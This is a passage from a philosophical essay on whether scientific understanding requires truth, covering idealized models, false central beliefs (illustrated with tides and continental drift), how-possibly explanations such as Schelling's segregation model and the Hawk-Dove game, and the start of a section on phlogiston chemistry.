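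Collin Rice thinks that the most important truths are those about what depends on what, and that a model can supply them even when it distorts factors that matter. Strevens disagrees, holding that a good idealization distorts only what makes no difference. Rice's main examples are optimality models, the kind Zach used. Biologists who build them commonly assume that a population is infinite and that selection pressures never change. Population size can matter a great deal, because chance can eliminate a useful trait from a small group. The models may still be right about which behaviour selection favours and how this would change with the circumstances.

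Liquid helium, one of the examples in Doyle and colleagues' paper, fits Rice's account better than Strevens's. The model that ignores the forces between helium atoms predicts that the liquid becomes a superfluid at a temperature about a kelvin too high, so the forces matter. But the model also implies that the change depends on a quantum property of helium-4 atoms that allows any number of them to share one state. Helium-3 atoms lack this property, and liquid helium-3 becomes a superfluid only within a few thousandths of a degree of absolute zero, by a more complicated process. A physicist can therefore learn a true dependence from a model that leaves out an important factor. She needs independent evidence, though, because the model gives her no reason to trust its prediction of a transition more than its prediction of the temperature.

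### Boiling water and infinitely many molecules

Every factivist reply so far requires a truth that the false assumption points to or that could replace it. Phase transitions, such as boiling, are a harder case because the falsehood is in the theory's definition of what it is meant to explain.

In statistical mechanics, physicists define a phase transition as a point where a quantity called the free energy does not vary smoothly. At the boiling point it has a kink, which corresponds to the sudden jump in volume when water becomes steam. They calculate the free energy from the logarithm of the partition function, Z. For any finite number of molecules with realistic forces, Z is a sum of smooth positive terms, so its logarithm is smooth too and there can be no kink. Kinks appear only in the thermodynamic limit, where the number of molecules goes to infinity. A kettle holds a finite number of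 molecules, so by this definition the water in it cannot undergo a phase transition.

The factivist can answer that the free energy of a real kettle has a bend too sharp for anyone to distinguish from a kink. A crude calculation shows how sharp. Suppose that N water molecules at atmospheric pressure must be either all liquid or all vapour. The odds in favour of vapour at temperature T are then

e^(13.1 N (T − T₀)/T)

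where T₀ is the boiling point, 373 kelvin, and 13.1 comes from the measured heat needed to boil water. The probability of vapour rises from 10% to 90% over a range of about 125/N kelvin. For a hundred molecules the range is more than a degree. For 10²² molecules, about a third of a gram, it is roughly 10⁻²⁰ of a degree, which no thermometer could detect. The infinite model works because the range shrinks as the sample grows, and this is a truth about finite samples.

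John Norton supports this answer by distinguishing approximation from idealization. An approximation is an inexact description of the real system, while an idealization introduces a second, fictitious system. He argues that taking the thermodynamic limit need not involve idealization. One of his examples is a ball of radius 1 stretched into an ever longer cigar shape. The ratio of its surface to its volume approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36, while an infinitely long cylinder of the same radius has a ratio of exactly 2. Since 2.36 is a good approximation for a long cigar but false of the infinite cylinder, someone who uses it is not describing an infinite object. Similarly, a physicist can say that the free energy per molecule comes as close as she likes to a function with a kink as samples get larger, without describing an infinite kettle.

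Robert Batterman disagrees, and his best evidence is the behaviour of fluids near the critical point, the temperature and pressure beyond which liquid and vapour are no longer distinct. As a fluid approaches this point from below, the difference in density between its liquid and its vapour shrinks roughly as the cube root of the difference between its temperature and the critical temperature. Chemically very different fluids follow the same rule, and so do some magnets, with magnetization in place of the density difference. Physicists explain this by averaging over small blocks of the material, then over larger blocks, and so on. The molecular details fade with each round, until very different systems have the same description. Exactly at the critical point the averaging never ends, which is possible only in an infinite system. Batterman concludes that the infinite limit is essential to explaining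 why the details don't matter.

A factivist can say that in a large finite sample the details fade over many rounds, until the blocks are as big as the container, and can argue, probably correctly, that this is enough to explain what people measure. The false assumption of an infinite sample is then dispensable in principle, but physicists usually still start from it and add corrections to work out how the finite sample behaves. Doyle and colleagues mention the dispute between Norton and Batterman in a footnote and leave it open.

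### If the falsehood cannot be removed

Tamer Nawar argues that a true claim can always replace a known falsehood. Instead of "molecules have no size", a physicist can hold that molecules have a size which is irrelevant under certain conditions. Nawar considers this better because someone who holds it also knows that she is idealizing. He adds that chemists often describe the ideal gas law as a limiting law, which holds exactly only as the pressure approaches zero, and that the law is true on that interpretation.

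Elgin objects that if a speaker states a law along with the conditions under which it holds, listeners will infer that the law is no help outside those conditions. Nawar replies that the speaker can easily correct this by adding that the law is a good rule of thumb elsewhere. In any case, what listeners infer from a remark has no bearing on what the speaker has grasped.

Nawar is right about both points, but his true claims justify the physicist in reasoning from the falsehood without replacing it as a premise. If she knows that size is irrelevant here, she may calculate as if molecules had no size, but the calculation still relies on that false assumption. His argument shows that she need not believe a falsehood, but not that she could reason without using one.

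Ross maintains that a falsehood can be indispensable to how a person came to understand something without being part of her understanding. Le Bihan, in *Partial truth versus felicitous falsehoods* (2021), holds that falsehoods are valuable as instruments because they give people access to the partial truths in a model, and that the model's value for knowledge ultimately rests on its partial accuracy. Le Bihan presents this as the best interpretation of Elgin's view, not a refutation of it. If instruments can be indispensable, then factivism is compatible with Elgin's claim that science will never get rid of its idealizations. Similarly, nobody can see Neptune without a telescope or binoculars, but these instruments are not part of Neptune.

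### What the two sides still disagree about

Much of the dispute is about the word "understanding". Ross lists Strevens among the philosophers who sympathize with strict factivism, while Doyle and colleagues call him a non-factivist. Each classification is correct by its own test. Doyle and colleagues ask whether a person would understand better if she replaced the falsehood with something more accurate, and Strevens thinks she often would not. Ross asks whether the person who understands has to have any false beliefs, and Strevens thinks she does not. A physicist who uses the ideal gas law and knows its limits has non-factive understanding by the first test and factive understanding by the second, even if everyone agrees about what she believes.

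Whether her ability to make new calculations counts as understanding is also partly a question about the word "understanding". Ross borrows a distinction from Paulina Sliwa between having the capacity to understand something and understanding it. On this view, a person who could infer a truth from a falsehood has only the capacity until she makes the inference. This is odd for someone who can work out the pressure in any flask of thin gas, since she does not seem to understand gases better each time she does the calculation for another flask. Counting the ability itself as understanding, as most accounts of grasp do, gives one a reason to count the assumptions she reasons from as well. A factivist can still call those assumptions suppositions and leave them out.

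Strevens and Rice disagree about how models work, and changing the definition of "understanding" would not settle that. If a good model distorts only factors that make no difference, scientists can tell where it will fail by asking when a distorted factor starts to matter, as they can with carbon dioxide in a small container. If a model can be useful while distorting factors that do matter, as with liquid helium, its assumptions do not reliably show where it will fail, and scientists have to find out by experiment or with a better theory. Both kinds of model exist, so scientists need to know which kind they are using.

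## How many false beliefs can a person hold and still understand?

The physicist who uses the ideal gas law does not believe the false assumptions she reasons from. But many people who seem to understand a subject hold false beliefs about it. Some are beginners, like the child in Elgin's example who thinks humans descended from apes, and others are experts who have made a mistake. The distinction between accepting a claim and believing it does not help with these cases, so anyone who thinks understanding requires truth has to decide how much error is compatible with understanding.

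### All true or all false

Rancourt (2014), in *Better understanding through falsehood*, imagines Sally, an expert on the circulatory system of bats who has one false belief about a minor part of it. She can explain in detail how everything else works, and her experiments on it succeed. If understanding a subject required having only true beliefs about it, Sally would not understand the circulatory system of bats, and hardly any other expert would understand anything either.

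Ross defends strict factivism in *The truth about better understanding?* without accepting this result. He holds that understanding consists only of true beliefs, which a person can have alongside some false ones. On this view, Sally's error is not part of her understanding, but it does not stop her from understanding. This is much more plausible than requiring Sally to be right about everything, although it leaves open how much a false belief can damage understanding.

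The opposite extreme is the view that a person can understand a subject even if none of her beliefs about it are true. Carter and Gordon (2016), in *Objectual Understanding, Factivity and Belief*, think that Zagzebski is tacitly committed to this view. Their most serious objection is that coherent delusions would count as understanding. For example, a drug might convince a man that his neighbours are plotting to poison him. He might have an explanation for every parked car and closed curtain, and his explanations might fit together, but he would not understand his neighbours.

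Carter and Gordon add that two people who deny all of each other's beliefs about a subject could understand it equally well. When Ann believes something and Bill denies it, one of them is right. So if all of Ann's beliefs about the subject are false, all of Bill's are true, and they could still understand it equally well.

People also treat facts as relevant when they argue about who understands what. Someone who learns that the books her friend read on quantum mechanics were shams full of false information will stop saying that he understands the subject, however well he remembers them. Carter and Gordon suspect that the all-false view appeals to people because they confuse understanding with intelligibility, which the friend and the deluded man both have. They also cite Elgin as allowing some entirely non-factive understanding, but the delusion objection does not refute her view, because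 she requires an account to be at least as reasonable as any available alternative.

### Kvanvig's compromise

Kvanvig's moderate factivism, which he proposed in 2003 and defended again in 2009, allows mistakes only in peripheral beliefs. Sally passes this test, but the deluded man fails it because his belief in the plot is central and false. Kvanvig can also allow for better and worse understanding, since people who share the central truths may differ in how many other true and false beliefs they hold.

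Doyle and colleagues count Kvanvig, Greco and Moti Mizrahi as quasi-factivists. Ross uses the same label for anyone who allows false beliefs as long as they are peripheral, or as long as most of the person's beliefs are true. These conditions differ, because someone could be right about ninety-nine details and wrong about the one claim that connects them. In his later book, Khalifa loosens the truth requirement instead. For minimal understanding of why something happened, he requires only that a person believe an approximately true explanation. Elgin sees this as already a concession, since she counts approximate truths as strictly false. Even Pritchard, who thinks truth is the fundamental good in inquiry, grants that understanding a subject may well involve some false beliefs.

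People understand theories that are false in nearly every detail, which seems to be a counterexample to Kvanvig's view. Rancourt claims to understand several conspiracy theories about the assassination of John F. Kennedy. Carter and Gordon's example is Helena, a student who reads all of Ptolemy's *Almagest*, an ancient treatise that puts the Earth at the centre of the universe, and gets a perfect score in the exam. They answer that if Helena knows the theory is false, she believes that according to Ptolemy the Sun goes round the Earth, and this belief is true.

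That answer is convincing, but Carter and Gordon also hold that if Helena believed the theory, she would not understand it. That would mean Ptolemy did not understand his own theory. A better view is that if Helena believed the theory, she would understand it but not the heavens, because she would be right about what Ptolemy claimed and wrong about how the planets move. Similarly, the deluded man understands his story but not his neighbours.

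The distinction between a theory and its subject also helps with the case of Stella, which Gordon adapts from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey. Stella teaches graduate seminars on evolution, and her colleagues admire her command of the theory, but she believes it is false because of her religious faith. She clearly understands the theory. Gordon thinks she is also in a better position than someone who has mastered astrology without believing it, since evolutionary theory is well founded. However, Gordon points out that she probably reasons from the theory only in the classroom. If so, she will give wrong answers outside it about why living things are as they are, which is a good reason to doubt that she understands the history of life.

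### Eight beliefs about the tides

Kvanvig's compromise is only as clear as his distinction between central and peripheral beliefs, and Gordon complains that views like his have relied mostly on aphorism and analogy to explain it. A small example can help. Suppose that a woman who has never seen the sea believes the following:

1. The Moon raises tides because it pulls harder on the near side of the Earth than on the far side, which tends to pile up water on both sides.
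2. Gravity increases in proportion to mass and weakens with the square of distance.
3. The Earth turns beneath the raised water once a day.
4. The Moon circles the Earth about once a month, in the direction in which the Earth turns.
5. The Sun raises tides in the same way as the Moon, but they are less than half as high.
6. The length and shape of a bay can make its tides much larger.
7. The world's highest tides are in the Bay of Fundy in Canada.
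8. Newton published his explanation of the tides in 1687.

All eight are true, but they leave out a lot. Continents block the water and real tides travel around ocean basins as waves, so some coasts have only one high tide a day. The questions below do not cover these complications.

Now suppose that instead of belief 1, she thinks the Moon simply lifts the water beneath it. The table compares her answers to ten what-if questions.

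| What if … | Answer with belief 1 | Answer with the false belief |
|---|---|---|
| there were no Sun: how many high tides a day? | Two | One |
| the Earth turned twice as fast: how many high tides in 24 hours? | About four | About two |
| the Moon pulled equally on every part of the Earth, in the same direction: would it raise tides? | No | Yes |
| the Moon were twice as far away: how high would its tides be? | An eighth as high | A quarter as high |
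| the Sun and Moon were on opposite sides of the Earth: would tides be larger or smaller than average? | Larger | Smaller |
| the Moon had twice the mass: how high would its tides be? | Twice as high | Twice as high |
| the Moon disappeared: would there be any tides? | Yes, smaller ones | Yes, smaller ones |
| the Moon circled the other way: would high tide come earlier or later each day? | Earlier | Earlier |
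| the Moon always stayed above one spot: would its tides rise and fall? | No | No |
| engineers shortened a long bay: could its tides change? | Yes | Yes |

Five of the ten answers change. In the fourth question, for example, she uses the Moon's pull, which shrinks with the square of distance, instead of the difference between its pull on the two sides of the Earth, which shrinks with the cube.

If she is instead right about the Moon but wrong about Newton's date, none of the answers change. If her only mistake is thinking that the Sun raises no tides, two answers change. She will expect no tides without the Moon, and she will see no reason for larger tides when the Sun and Moon are on opposite sides of the Earth. In all three cases seven of her eight beliefs are true, so counting false beliefs does not distinguish them.

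The numbers five, two and zero are only an illustration, because they depend on which questions are asked. Belief 6 would matter far more if the ten questions were about bays, and so would the belief about Newton's date if they were about the history of science.

### What makes a belief central?

On one account, a belief is central if many of a person's other beliefs depend on it. Gordon imagines discovering that a relative, Abel, who has spent years in prison for murder, is innocent. His family would have to revise their beliefs about his character, his habits and his reasons for many things he did. By contrast, someone who learns that Socialist realism began in Russia in 1932, not 1931, can keep nearly all her other beliefs about Russian history.

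Dependence works well in these cases, but it varies with how a person arranges her beliefs. A student who memorized the eight sentences separately and infers nothing from them has no central beliefs, so he cannot have a false one. He still does not understand the tides, because he lacks grasp. A numerologist might base all his beliefs about the tides on the digits of 1687, but this would not make the date central to the tides.

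Testing whether the belief concerns part of the correct explanation avoids this problem. The explanation of tides includes the Moon's uneven pull but not Newton's date, regardless of what anyone believes. The test also gives the right result for the owner who blames an arsonist for a fire that bad wiring caused. It is harder to apply to a subject such as Comanche history, which has no single explanation, and it does not rank the parts of an explanation by importance. If the woman thought that gravity weakens in simple proportion to distance, she would be wrong about part of the correct explanation, but only her answer about a more distant Moon would change.

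Carter and Gordon report a third proposal, from the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld, that practical considerations determine which beliefs are central. This explains why a historian of science should care more about 1687 than a sailor should. But a harbour master who reads the times of high water from a printed table can do her job perfectly while thinking that the Moon lifts only the water beneath it. If her job determined which beliefs were central, this mistake would not count against her understanding of the tides, but it seems that it should.

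Gordon also ties centrality to use, by asking how much a mistake would harm someone's predictions. She considers a similar problem, in which a person uses higher mathematics only to analyse football statistics. Her solution is to consider a suitably wide range of predictions about the subject, including ones the person will never make. This is the best of the proposals, because it links centrality to what people can do with their beliefs without letting one person's job or hobbies determine which beliefs are central. Gordon does not settle how wide the range should be. Her solution also implies that centrality comes in degrees, so Kvanvig has to say how much a mistake must harm someone's predictions for the belief to count as central.

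### The child who thinks humans descended from apes

The eight-year-old in Elgin's example believes that humans descended from apes. Elgin contrasts this with the more sophisticated view that humans and the other great apes share an ancestor that was not, strictly speaking, an ape. But many biologists would call that ancestor an ape, since it belongs to the same branch of the family tree, so the child may be right. A child who thinks that humans descended from chimpanzees is a better example. Her belief is false and central to what she thinks about human evolution, so on Kvanvig's view she does not understand it. Yet she seems to understand it better than the child in Elgin's comparison who thinks that humans evolved from butterflies.

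Ross attributes the difference to the true beliefs that usually accompany the false one. A child who believes that humans descended from apes normally also believes that humans have non-human ancestors, that humans and apes have a lot in common, and that the change was gradual.

Ross supports this with two comparisons. In the first, two children both falsely believe that humans descended from apes, but one thinks the change took a very long time and the other thinks it happened overnight. The child who believes in gradual change understands evolution better, and the false belief cannot be the reason, because they share it. In the second, two children already have all the associated true beliefs. One of them then comes to believe that humans descended from apes, but infers no other truths from it. Ross sees no reason to think that her understanding has improved.

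These comparisons are good evidence that the false belief contributes nothing by itself, but they do not help Kvanvig. Ross agrees with Elgin that the child understands something about evolution while holding a false central belief, and disagrees only about whether that belief is part of her understanding. So his strict factivism is more tolerant of the child than Kvanvig's moderate view is.

Ross leaves open whether a false belief can lower someone's understanding, but he suspects that it does so only by keeping out true beliefs. The woman who thinks that the Moon lifts only the water beneath it answers five of the ten questions wrongly. A woman who has no idea how the Moon raises tides can say only that she doesn't know. Neither has the true belief she needs, so if Ross is right, the first woman's mistake doesn't in itself make her understanding worse than the second's. But the second woman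 at least knows what she is missing, while the first will confidently rely on her wrong answers. Ross could reply that the second woman knows her own limits better but doesn't understand the tides any better.

### An expert with one false central belief

Harold Jeffreys, a British geophysicist, argued in 1926 that the Earth's core is liquid, as geophysicists still believe, and later helped compile tables of how long earthquake waves take to travel through the Earth. He also rejected continental drift until he died in 1989, long after most geologists had accepted that the continents move. This movement is central to geology by almost any test, since geologists use it to explain where mountains, volcanoes and earthquakes occur.

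On Kvanvig's view, Jeffreys did not understand the geology of the Earth. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that moderate factivism also implies that someone with a single false central belief does not understand a large subject, even if they are right about everything peripheral in it. It suggests that people do not normally attribute understanding this way, and that moderate factivists need to explain the mismatch.

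Gordon accepts that Copernicus did not understand the cosmos, and adds that nobody does, because physicists think that about 70% of it is dark energy, which they do not understand. But she argues that he could still understand the relationship between the Earth and the Sun, because his mistaken belief about the Sun's absolute position is not central to it. His belief that the Earth's orbit is a circle is harder to set aside, since it is about that relationship. Khalifa's weaker requirement helps with this belief, because the orbit is so nearly circular that its longest and shortest diameters differ by only about 0.014%.

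In the same way, Gordon could say that Jeffreys understood earthquake waves but not the geology of the Earth. This is a reasonable description of what he got right and wrong. But a schoolchild who has learned that the continents move, and roughly how this makes mountains, has no false central beliefs about geology, so on Kvanvig's view she could understand the geology of the Earth while Jeffreys could not. It is more natural to say that Jeffreys understood it far better than she does, despite a serious mistake.

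### A threshold or a scale

If understanding comes in degrees, a false central belief can reduce it without destroying it. In *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, Wei (2026) describes a child who can say that the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth going round it. A teacher may credit the child with understanding why the Earth orbits the Sun, though nobody in an astrophysics seminar would. Wei thinks the standard differs between the two settings while the child's grasp stays the same. Wei builds a formal logic with numbered standards, in which meeting a stronger standard entails meeting the weaker ones, and ideal understanding means meeting them all. The logic doesn't specify what makes one standard stronger than another, so we cannot use it to work out how much a particular mistake matters.

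Wilkenfeld discusses a similar case and holds that a student can understand history in his introductory class but not in a room with a panel of experts. Carter replies that a more demanding setting is a reason to credit the student with less understanding, not with none. Carter's view is an improvement, but it would be simpler to say that the student understands history equally well in both places and less well than the experts do, since his beliefs and abilities do not change when he walks into the room.

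On Christoph Baumberger's account, how well a person understands a subject depends on how well she grasps a theory of it, how well the theory fits the facts, and how well justified her commitment to it is. The context determines how much of this she needs to count as understanding the subject outright. The woman who is wrong about how the Moon raises tides may understand them well enough for a conversation on the beach, but not well enough to design a tidal power station.

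A scale of this kind cannot be a count of true beliefs. Rancourt imagines John and Larry, who each write an essay about a woman called Susan. Every statement in both essays is true, but John's anecdotes capture her character while Larry's give a completely misleading picture of her. Unless Larry meant to mislead, he understands Susan less well. Rancourt therefore measures understanding by how well people reason about a subject and answer new questions about it. He argues that a person can improve on these measures while her beliefs become less accurate overall, for example by believing an approximation to be exactly true. Ross could explain this improvement in the same way as the child's.

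A scale of understanding also needs a minimum. The deluded man knows his neighbours' names and what cars they drive, and he may even predict correctly when one of them will come home, but he does not understand their behaviour even a little. Khalifa's requirement of an approximately true explanation excludes him, because there is no plot or anything like one. The child who thinks humans descended from chimpanzees can meet the requirement if she also believes that the change was gradual, since humans did gradually evolve from ancestors that were in many ways like apes.

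## What is understood from a model of how something could happen?

Khalifa holds that understanding requires at least an approximately true explanation, but some respected scientific work does not try to give one. Economists, biologists and sociologists often build models that show how something could happen, without claiming that it did happen that way.

A model of how something could happen offers a how-possibly explanation. A how-actually explanation identifies the causes that really produced something, so its claims have to be true or approximately true. An inspector who finds that bad wiring burned a house down has a how-actually explanation of the fire. If she finds only that mice could have gnawed through a cable in the loft, she has a how-possibly explanation and still doesn't know why the house burned. Verreault-Julien (2018), in *How could models possibly provide how-possibly explanations?*,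 separates the two by whether they establish that something is a possible explanation or the actual one. On this account, a model is only evidence for such claims, so the same model could support either, depending on what else people know.

### Twelve houses on a ring road

The American economist Thomas Schelling published the best-known model of this kind in 1971. He wanted to know whether black and white households could end up living apart even if none of them insisted on it. He placed two kinds of agents on a grid. Each agent stays where it is if enough of its neighbours are of its own kind, and otherwise moves to an empty place where enough are.

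Suppose each household wants at least a third of its neighbours to be like itself. Twelve houses stand on a ring road, with type A households in the odd-numbered houses and type B households in the even-numbered ones. A household's neighbours are the occupants of the three houses on each side. Each household has six neighbours, two of them like itself, so nobody wants to move. An estate nearby also has empty houses, and a household with no neighbours is content.

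Then the household in house 1 leaves town for a new job.

| Event | Ring road, houses 1 to 12 | Estate |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A B A B A B A B A B A B | empty |
| The household in house 1 leaves town | – B A B A B A B A B A B | empty |
| The household in house 3 moves | – B – B A B A B A B A B | A |
| The household in house 5 moves | – B – B – B A B A B A B | A A |
| Those in houses 7, 9 and 11 move in turn | – B – B – B – B – B – B | A A A A A |

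After the first departure, the household in house 3 has only one A among its five neighbours. House 1 would also give it one A among five, so it moves to the estate. The household in house 5 is then left with one A among five neighbours, and the same thing happens all the way round the road. The B households are content throughout. At the end every household lives entirely among its own kind, although none asked for more than a third of its neighbours to be like it and all were content with an even mixture.

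This street is an extreme case, because everyone starts exactly at their limit. If the households had asked for only a fifth, nobody else would have moved. On large computer grids where agents start in random places, sorting is less complete but still far greater than anyone requires. Agents who ask for 30% typically end up with about 70%.

### The city, the possibility or the grid

The assumptions of Schelling's model of segregation are not true of Chicago. His agents know the colour of all their neighbours and can move whenever they are dissatisfied, and income and education make no difference to where they live. Someone who has mastered the model might still understand why Chicago is segregated, or might understand only how segregation could arise, or only the model itself, which is a game with letters on a grid.

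In *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016) defend the middle answer. They define a toy model as one that is extremely simple and strongly idealized. Some toy models belong to a well-confirmed theory, such as the model in which the Earth and the Sun are the only two bodies in space. Physicists can use Newton's mechanics to add the Moon and the other planets and work out how much difference they make, so the simple model can help explain the Earth's actual orbit. Schelling's model belongs to no such theory, because nobody has general laws for combining a preference about neighbours with mortgage rates and school places.

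They consider two other ways of connecting the model to actual cities. One is Strevens's view that an idealization marks a factor as making no difference. This works for forces between molecules in a thin gas, but it needs further argument here because income may well make a difference to segregation. The other is that the model describes what people tend to do when nothing else interferes. But in real cities other things always interfere, and without laws for combining causes we cannot infer what will happen from this tendency. They conclude that Schelling's model explains only how segregation is possible, and that a scientist who grasps it has how-possibly understanding. They do not claim this of every toy model without a theory behind it.

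Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, whose account of scientific understanding Reutlinger and his co-authors take as their starting point, think little of this kind of understanding and compare it to what astrology provides. The comparison is unfair because astrologers claim, falsely, that the planets do influence people's lives, whereas a careful user of Schelling's model claims only that mild preferences could divide a city.

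### Finding one's way among possibilities

The philosopher Robert Nozick wrote that explanation places a thing among its actual connections, while understanding places it in a "network of possibility" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Le Bihan's *Enlightening falsehoods* develops a similar idea into a full account, on which a person has some understanding of a phenomenon if she knows how to navigate some of the ways it could arise.

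Le Bihan describes three levels of this skill. The first is knowing how one possible set of dependencies would produce the phenomenon, as when someone can follow the moves round the ring road and say what would have stopped them. The second is knowing how different possibilities are related. A physicist at this level can say what ideal gases and van der Waals gases have in common, and which behaviour of real gases only van der Waals gases would show. The third is knowing the limits on all the possibilities. Le Bihan's example is Bell's theorem, which rules out any theory that reproduces all quantum phenomena while giving each experiment a single outcome and allowing no influences at a distance. The theorem does not explain any experiment, but a physicist who knows it understands quantum phenomena better.

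Ylikoski and Aydinonat (2011), in *Understanding with theoretical models*, apply something like the second level to Schelling. They argue that his model makes most sense as one of a cluster of related models, which belong to a menu of possible explanations of segregation. Someone who knows only the ring road might think that sorting depends on its odd starting arrangement, but versions with other neighbourhoods, other thresholds and random starts show that the process is much more general. The menu also includes strong prejudice, differences in income and discrimination by lenders. A researcher who knows these alternatives has a better idea of what to look for in a particular city.

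Le Bihan holds the more radical view that a correct explanation need not give better understanding of a phenomenon than an incorrect one. If two theories fit all the same observations and only one is true, experts on each can be equally good at working with their own theory. Le Bihan grants that at most one of them understands the world, but thinks both understand the phenomenon, meaning the world as it appears to us.

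This seems to imply that the owner of the burned house has understanding after all, since he knows how arson could burn a house down, even though he is wrong about the arsonist. Le Bihan can answer that phenomena, as she defines them, are stable and reproducible features of the world, such as lead melting at 327.5 degrees Celsius. House fires in general are arguably a phenomenon in this sense, and the owner understands one way they can start. But he doesn't understand his own fire, which is a single event. Similarly, someone who grasps Schelling's model understands something about segregation in general, but that doesn't amount to understanding why Chicago is segregated.

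Le Bihan also says her account doesn't make all theories equally good. Creationism, for example, gives very little understanding, because it accounts for few of the phenomena and has no interesting relations to other theories.

### Hawks and doves

Biologists use similar models to study restraint in fighting. In many snake species, for example, rival males wrestle without biting. The Hawk-Dove game, which grew out of work John Maynard Smith and George Price published in 1973, shows how such restraint could be in each animal's own interest.

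Two animals meet over something worth 2 units, such as a patch of food. A hawk always fights, and a dove makes a display but retreats if attacked. Two doves get 1 each on average, and a hawk that meets a dove takes all 2. When two hawks fight, one wins 2 and the other suffers an injury that costs 6, so they average −2. If p is the proportion of hawks in the population, then on average

- a hawk gets −2p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 4p
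- a dove gets 1 − p

Hawks and doves do equally well when p, the proportion of hawks, is a third. Doves do better and leave more offspring when there are more hawks than that, and hawks do when there are fewer. In general, the population settles at a proportion of hawks equal to the value of the prize divided by the cost of injury, provided the cost is greater than the value.

No real population matches the standard version of the game, which has an infinite population, pairs animals at random and allows them only two ways of behaving. Rohwer and Rice (2013), in *Hypothetical Pattern Idealization and Explanatory Models*, argue that existing accounts of idealization do not fit such cases, because biologists constructed an imaginary population to investigate a pattern that many species share, rather than simplifying a particular herd. Rohwer and Rice say that such models "aim to be explanatory,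 but do not aim to be explanations".

A biologist can learn from the game why costly injuries favour restraint without having explained the behaviour of any snake. To explain a snake's behaviour, she would have to estimate the costs and benefits for its species and check that the snakes differ in the ways the game assumes. Such details matter. In *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, a laboratory test, human players earned money continuously over 120-second periods according to the rules of the game. When all the players belonged to one population, the proportion of hawkish play came close to the predicted mixture. When the experimenters divided the same players into two populations and matched them across the divide, play moved towards an asymmetric outcome, although the payoffs were the same. The test shows that the mechanism can work in people who face these payoffs. It also suggests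 that a biologist needs to know how animals meet to tell which result to expect.

### When "it could happen" is worth knowing

A factivist can accept nearly everything so far. In *Understanding Realism* (2021), Rice argues against Elgin that scientific understanding is factive, and that people gain it by grasping true information about what is possible. On this reading, the false assumptions about Chicago do not undermine this understanding, because Schelling's model helps a person understand that mild preferences could segregate a city, which is true.

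True claims about possibility are very easy to make. If "possible" means only that we can't rule something out, then the less we know, the more is possible, as Verreault-Julien (2023) points out in *Three Strategies for Salvaging Epistemic Value in Deep Neural Network Modeling*. A visitor who knows nothing about Chicago can truthfully say that, for all she knows, a flood drove its residents into separate districts, but this gives her no understanding of segregation.

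Schelling's model does better than this because it comes with a demonstration. But the demonstration proves only that agents who follow this rule on such a grid will sort themselves. That mathematical result would hold even if no human being could have such preferences. To reach a conclusion about cities, we have to add that real people could have such preferences and could act on them. This is plausible, but we know it from what we know about people, not from the grid.

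The conclusion matters most to someone who believed the opposite. A person who thinks segregation always results from strong prejudice is making a claim about what must be so, and a single credible counterexample is enough to refute it. Reutlinger and colleagues regard refuting such claims as one of the main uses of toy models. The Hawk-Dove game provided a similar counterexample in biology, where many people had assumed that restraint in fighting must have evolved for the good of the species. Grüne-Yanoff's *Appraising Models Nonrepresentationally* distinguishes five kinds of learning from models of merely possible processes. In his view, people learn from such a model if it changes their confidence in a hypothesis about the world, including hypotheses about what is necessary or impossible.

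Invented numbers can show how this might work. Suppose a sociologist thinks that strong and mild preferences are equally likely in a city, that strong ones would segregate it 90% of the time, and that mild ones would do so 1% of the time. When she learns that the city is segregated, she should be about 99% confident that preferences there are strong. If Schelling's model then convinces her that mild preferences would segregate such a city 60% of the time, she should be only 60% confident. She has learned something relevant to an actual city, even though she doesn't believe the model describes it. But if she had never thought mild preferences were an unlikely cause, the model would hardly have changed her mind.

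Verreault-Julien (2019), in *Understanding does not depend on (causal) explanation*, goes further, arguing that models like Schelling's give understanding even though they do not explain anything in the strict sense. This is reasonable for someone who can say what would happen if households wanted a fifth of their neighbours to be like them instead of a third, since answering such questions is a large part of grasping the model. But it would be too generous to someone who remembers only that Schelling showed segregation to be possible without racism.

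### From "could" to "did"

To show that Schelling's process produced the segregation of a particular city, researchers would need evidence that its residents had mild preferences, could move freely, and moved because of who their neighbours were. They would also have to rule out the other possible explanations. The evidence from American cities fits these conditions poorly. In Chicago, courts enforced agreements that barred black people from buying or renting houses until 1948, and lenders kept refusing mortgages in black neighbourhoods long after that. When Reynolds Farley and other sociologists surveyed Detroit in 1976, more than half of the white respondents said they would be uncomfortable in a neighbourhood that was about one-third black. They wanted at least twice as many neighbours like themselves as the households on the ring road did.

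A possible explanation can do harm if people stop looking for the actual one once they have it. Someone who learns Schelling's model and nothing else may conclude that prejudice had little to do with segregation in Detroit, and so understand the city less well than a resident who has never heard of the model.

Researchers can also start from a toy model and make it more realistic. Reutlinger and colleagues describe a model of incomes in which pairs of people repeatedly pool all their money and divide it at random. A later version, in which people save part of their money, fits real incomes more closely. But realism can make a model harder to grasp. The sociologist Peter Hedström modelled unemployment among people in their early twenties in Stockholm with 87,924 agents, using real demographic data about this population. Reutlinger and colleagues doubt that anyone can grasp a model of this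 size, and conclude that it doesn't give understanding. This may be too strict. Although Hedström could not have worked out in his head what difference changing one assumption would make, he could change it and run the model again to find out.

Schelling's model can help explain why segregation persists after the strong prejudice and unfair laws that caused it are gone. At the end of the ring road example every household is content, so none has a reason to move back. If the household from house 1 returned to its old home, all its neighbours would be Bs, and it would move to the estate as well.

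## Did phlogiston chemists understand combustion?

Sociologists use Schelling's model without believing that real cities work exactly like his grid, but eighteenth-century chemists did believe in phlogiston, a substance they thought escaped from everything that burned. No such substance exists, so the central claim of their theory was false. They nevertheless used it to explain many experiments and predict the results of new ones, and philosophers disagree about whether the chemists understood fire.

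### How the theory worked

*The development of problems within the phlogiston theories, 1766–1791* (Blumenthal and Ladyman, 2017) traces phlogiston theory to the German chemist Georg Ernst Stahl. Stahl held that all matter consists of water and three kinds of earth, one of which, phlogiston, makes things flammable.

On his account, when charcoal or wax burns, its phlogiston escapes and produces heat and light. A metal heated in air loses its phlogiston more slowly and leaves a calx, a powdery ash that chemists now call an oxide. Air can absorb only a limited amount of phlogiston, which is why a candle in a closed jar goes out before it has burned down. Plants take phlogiston out of the air, so the world's fires never saturate the atmosphere.

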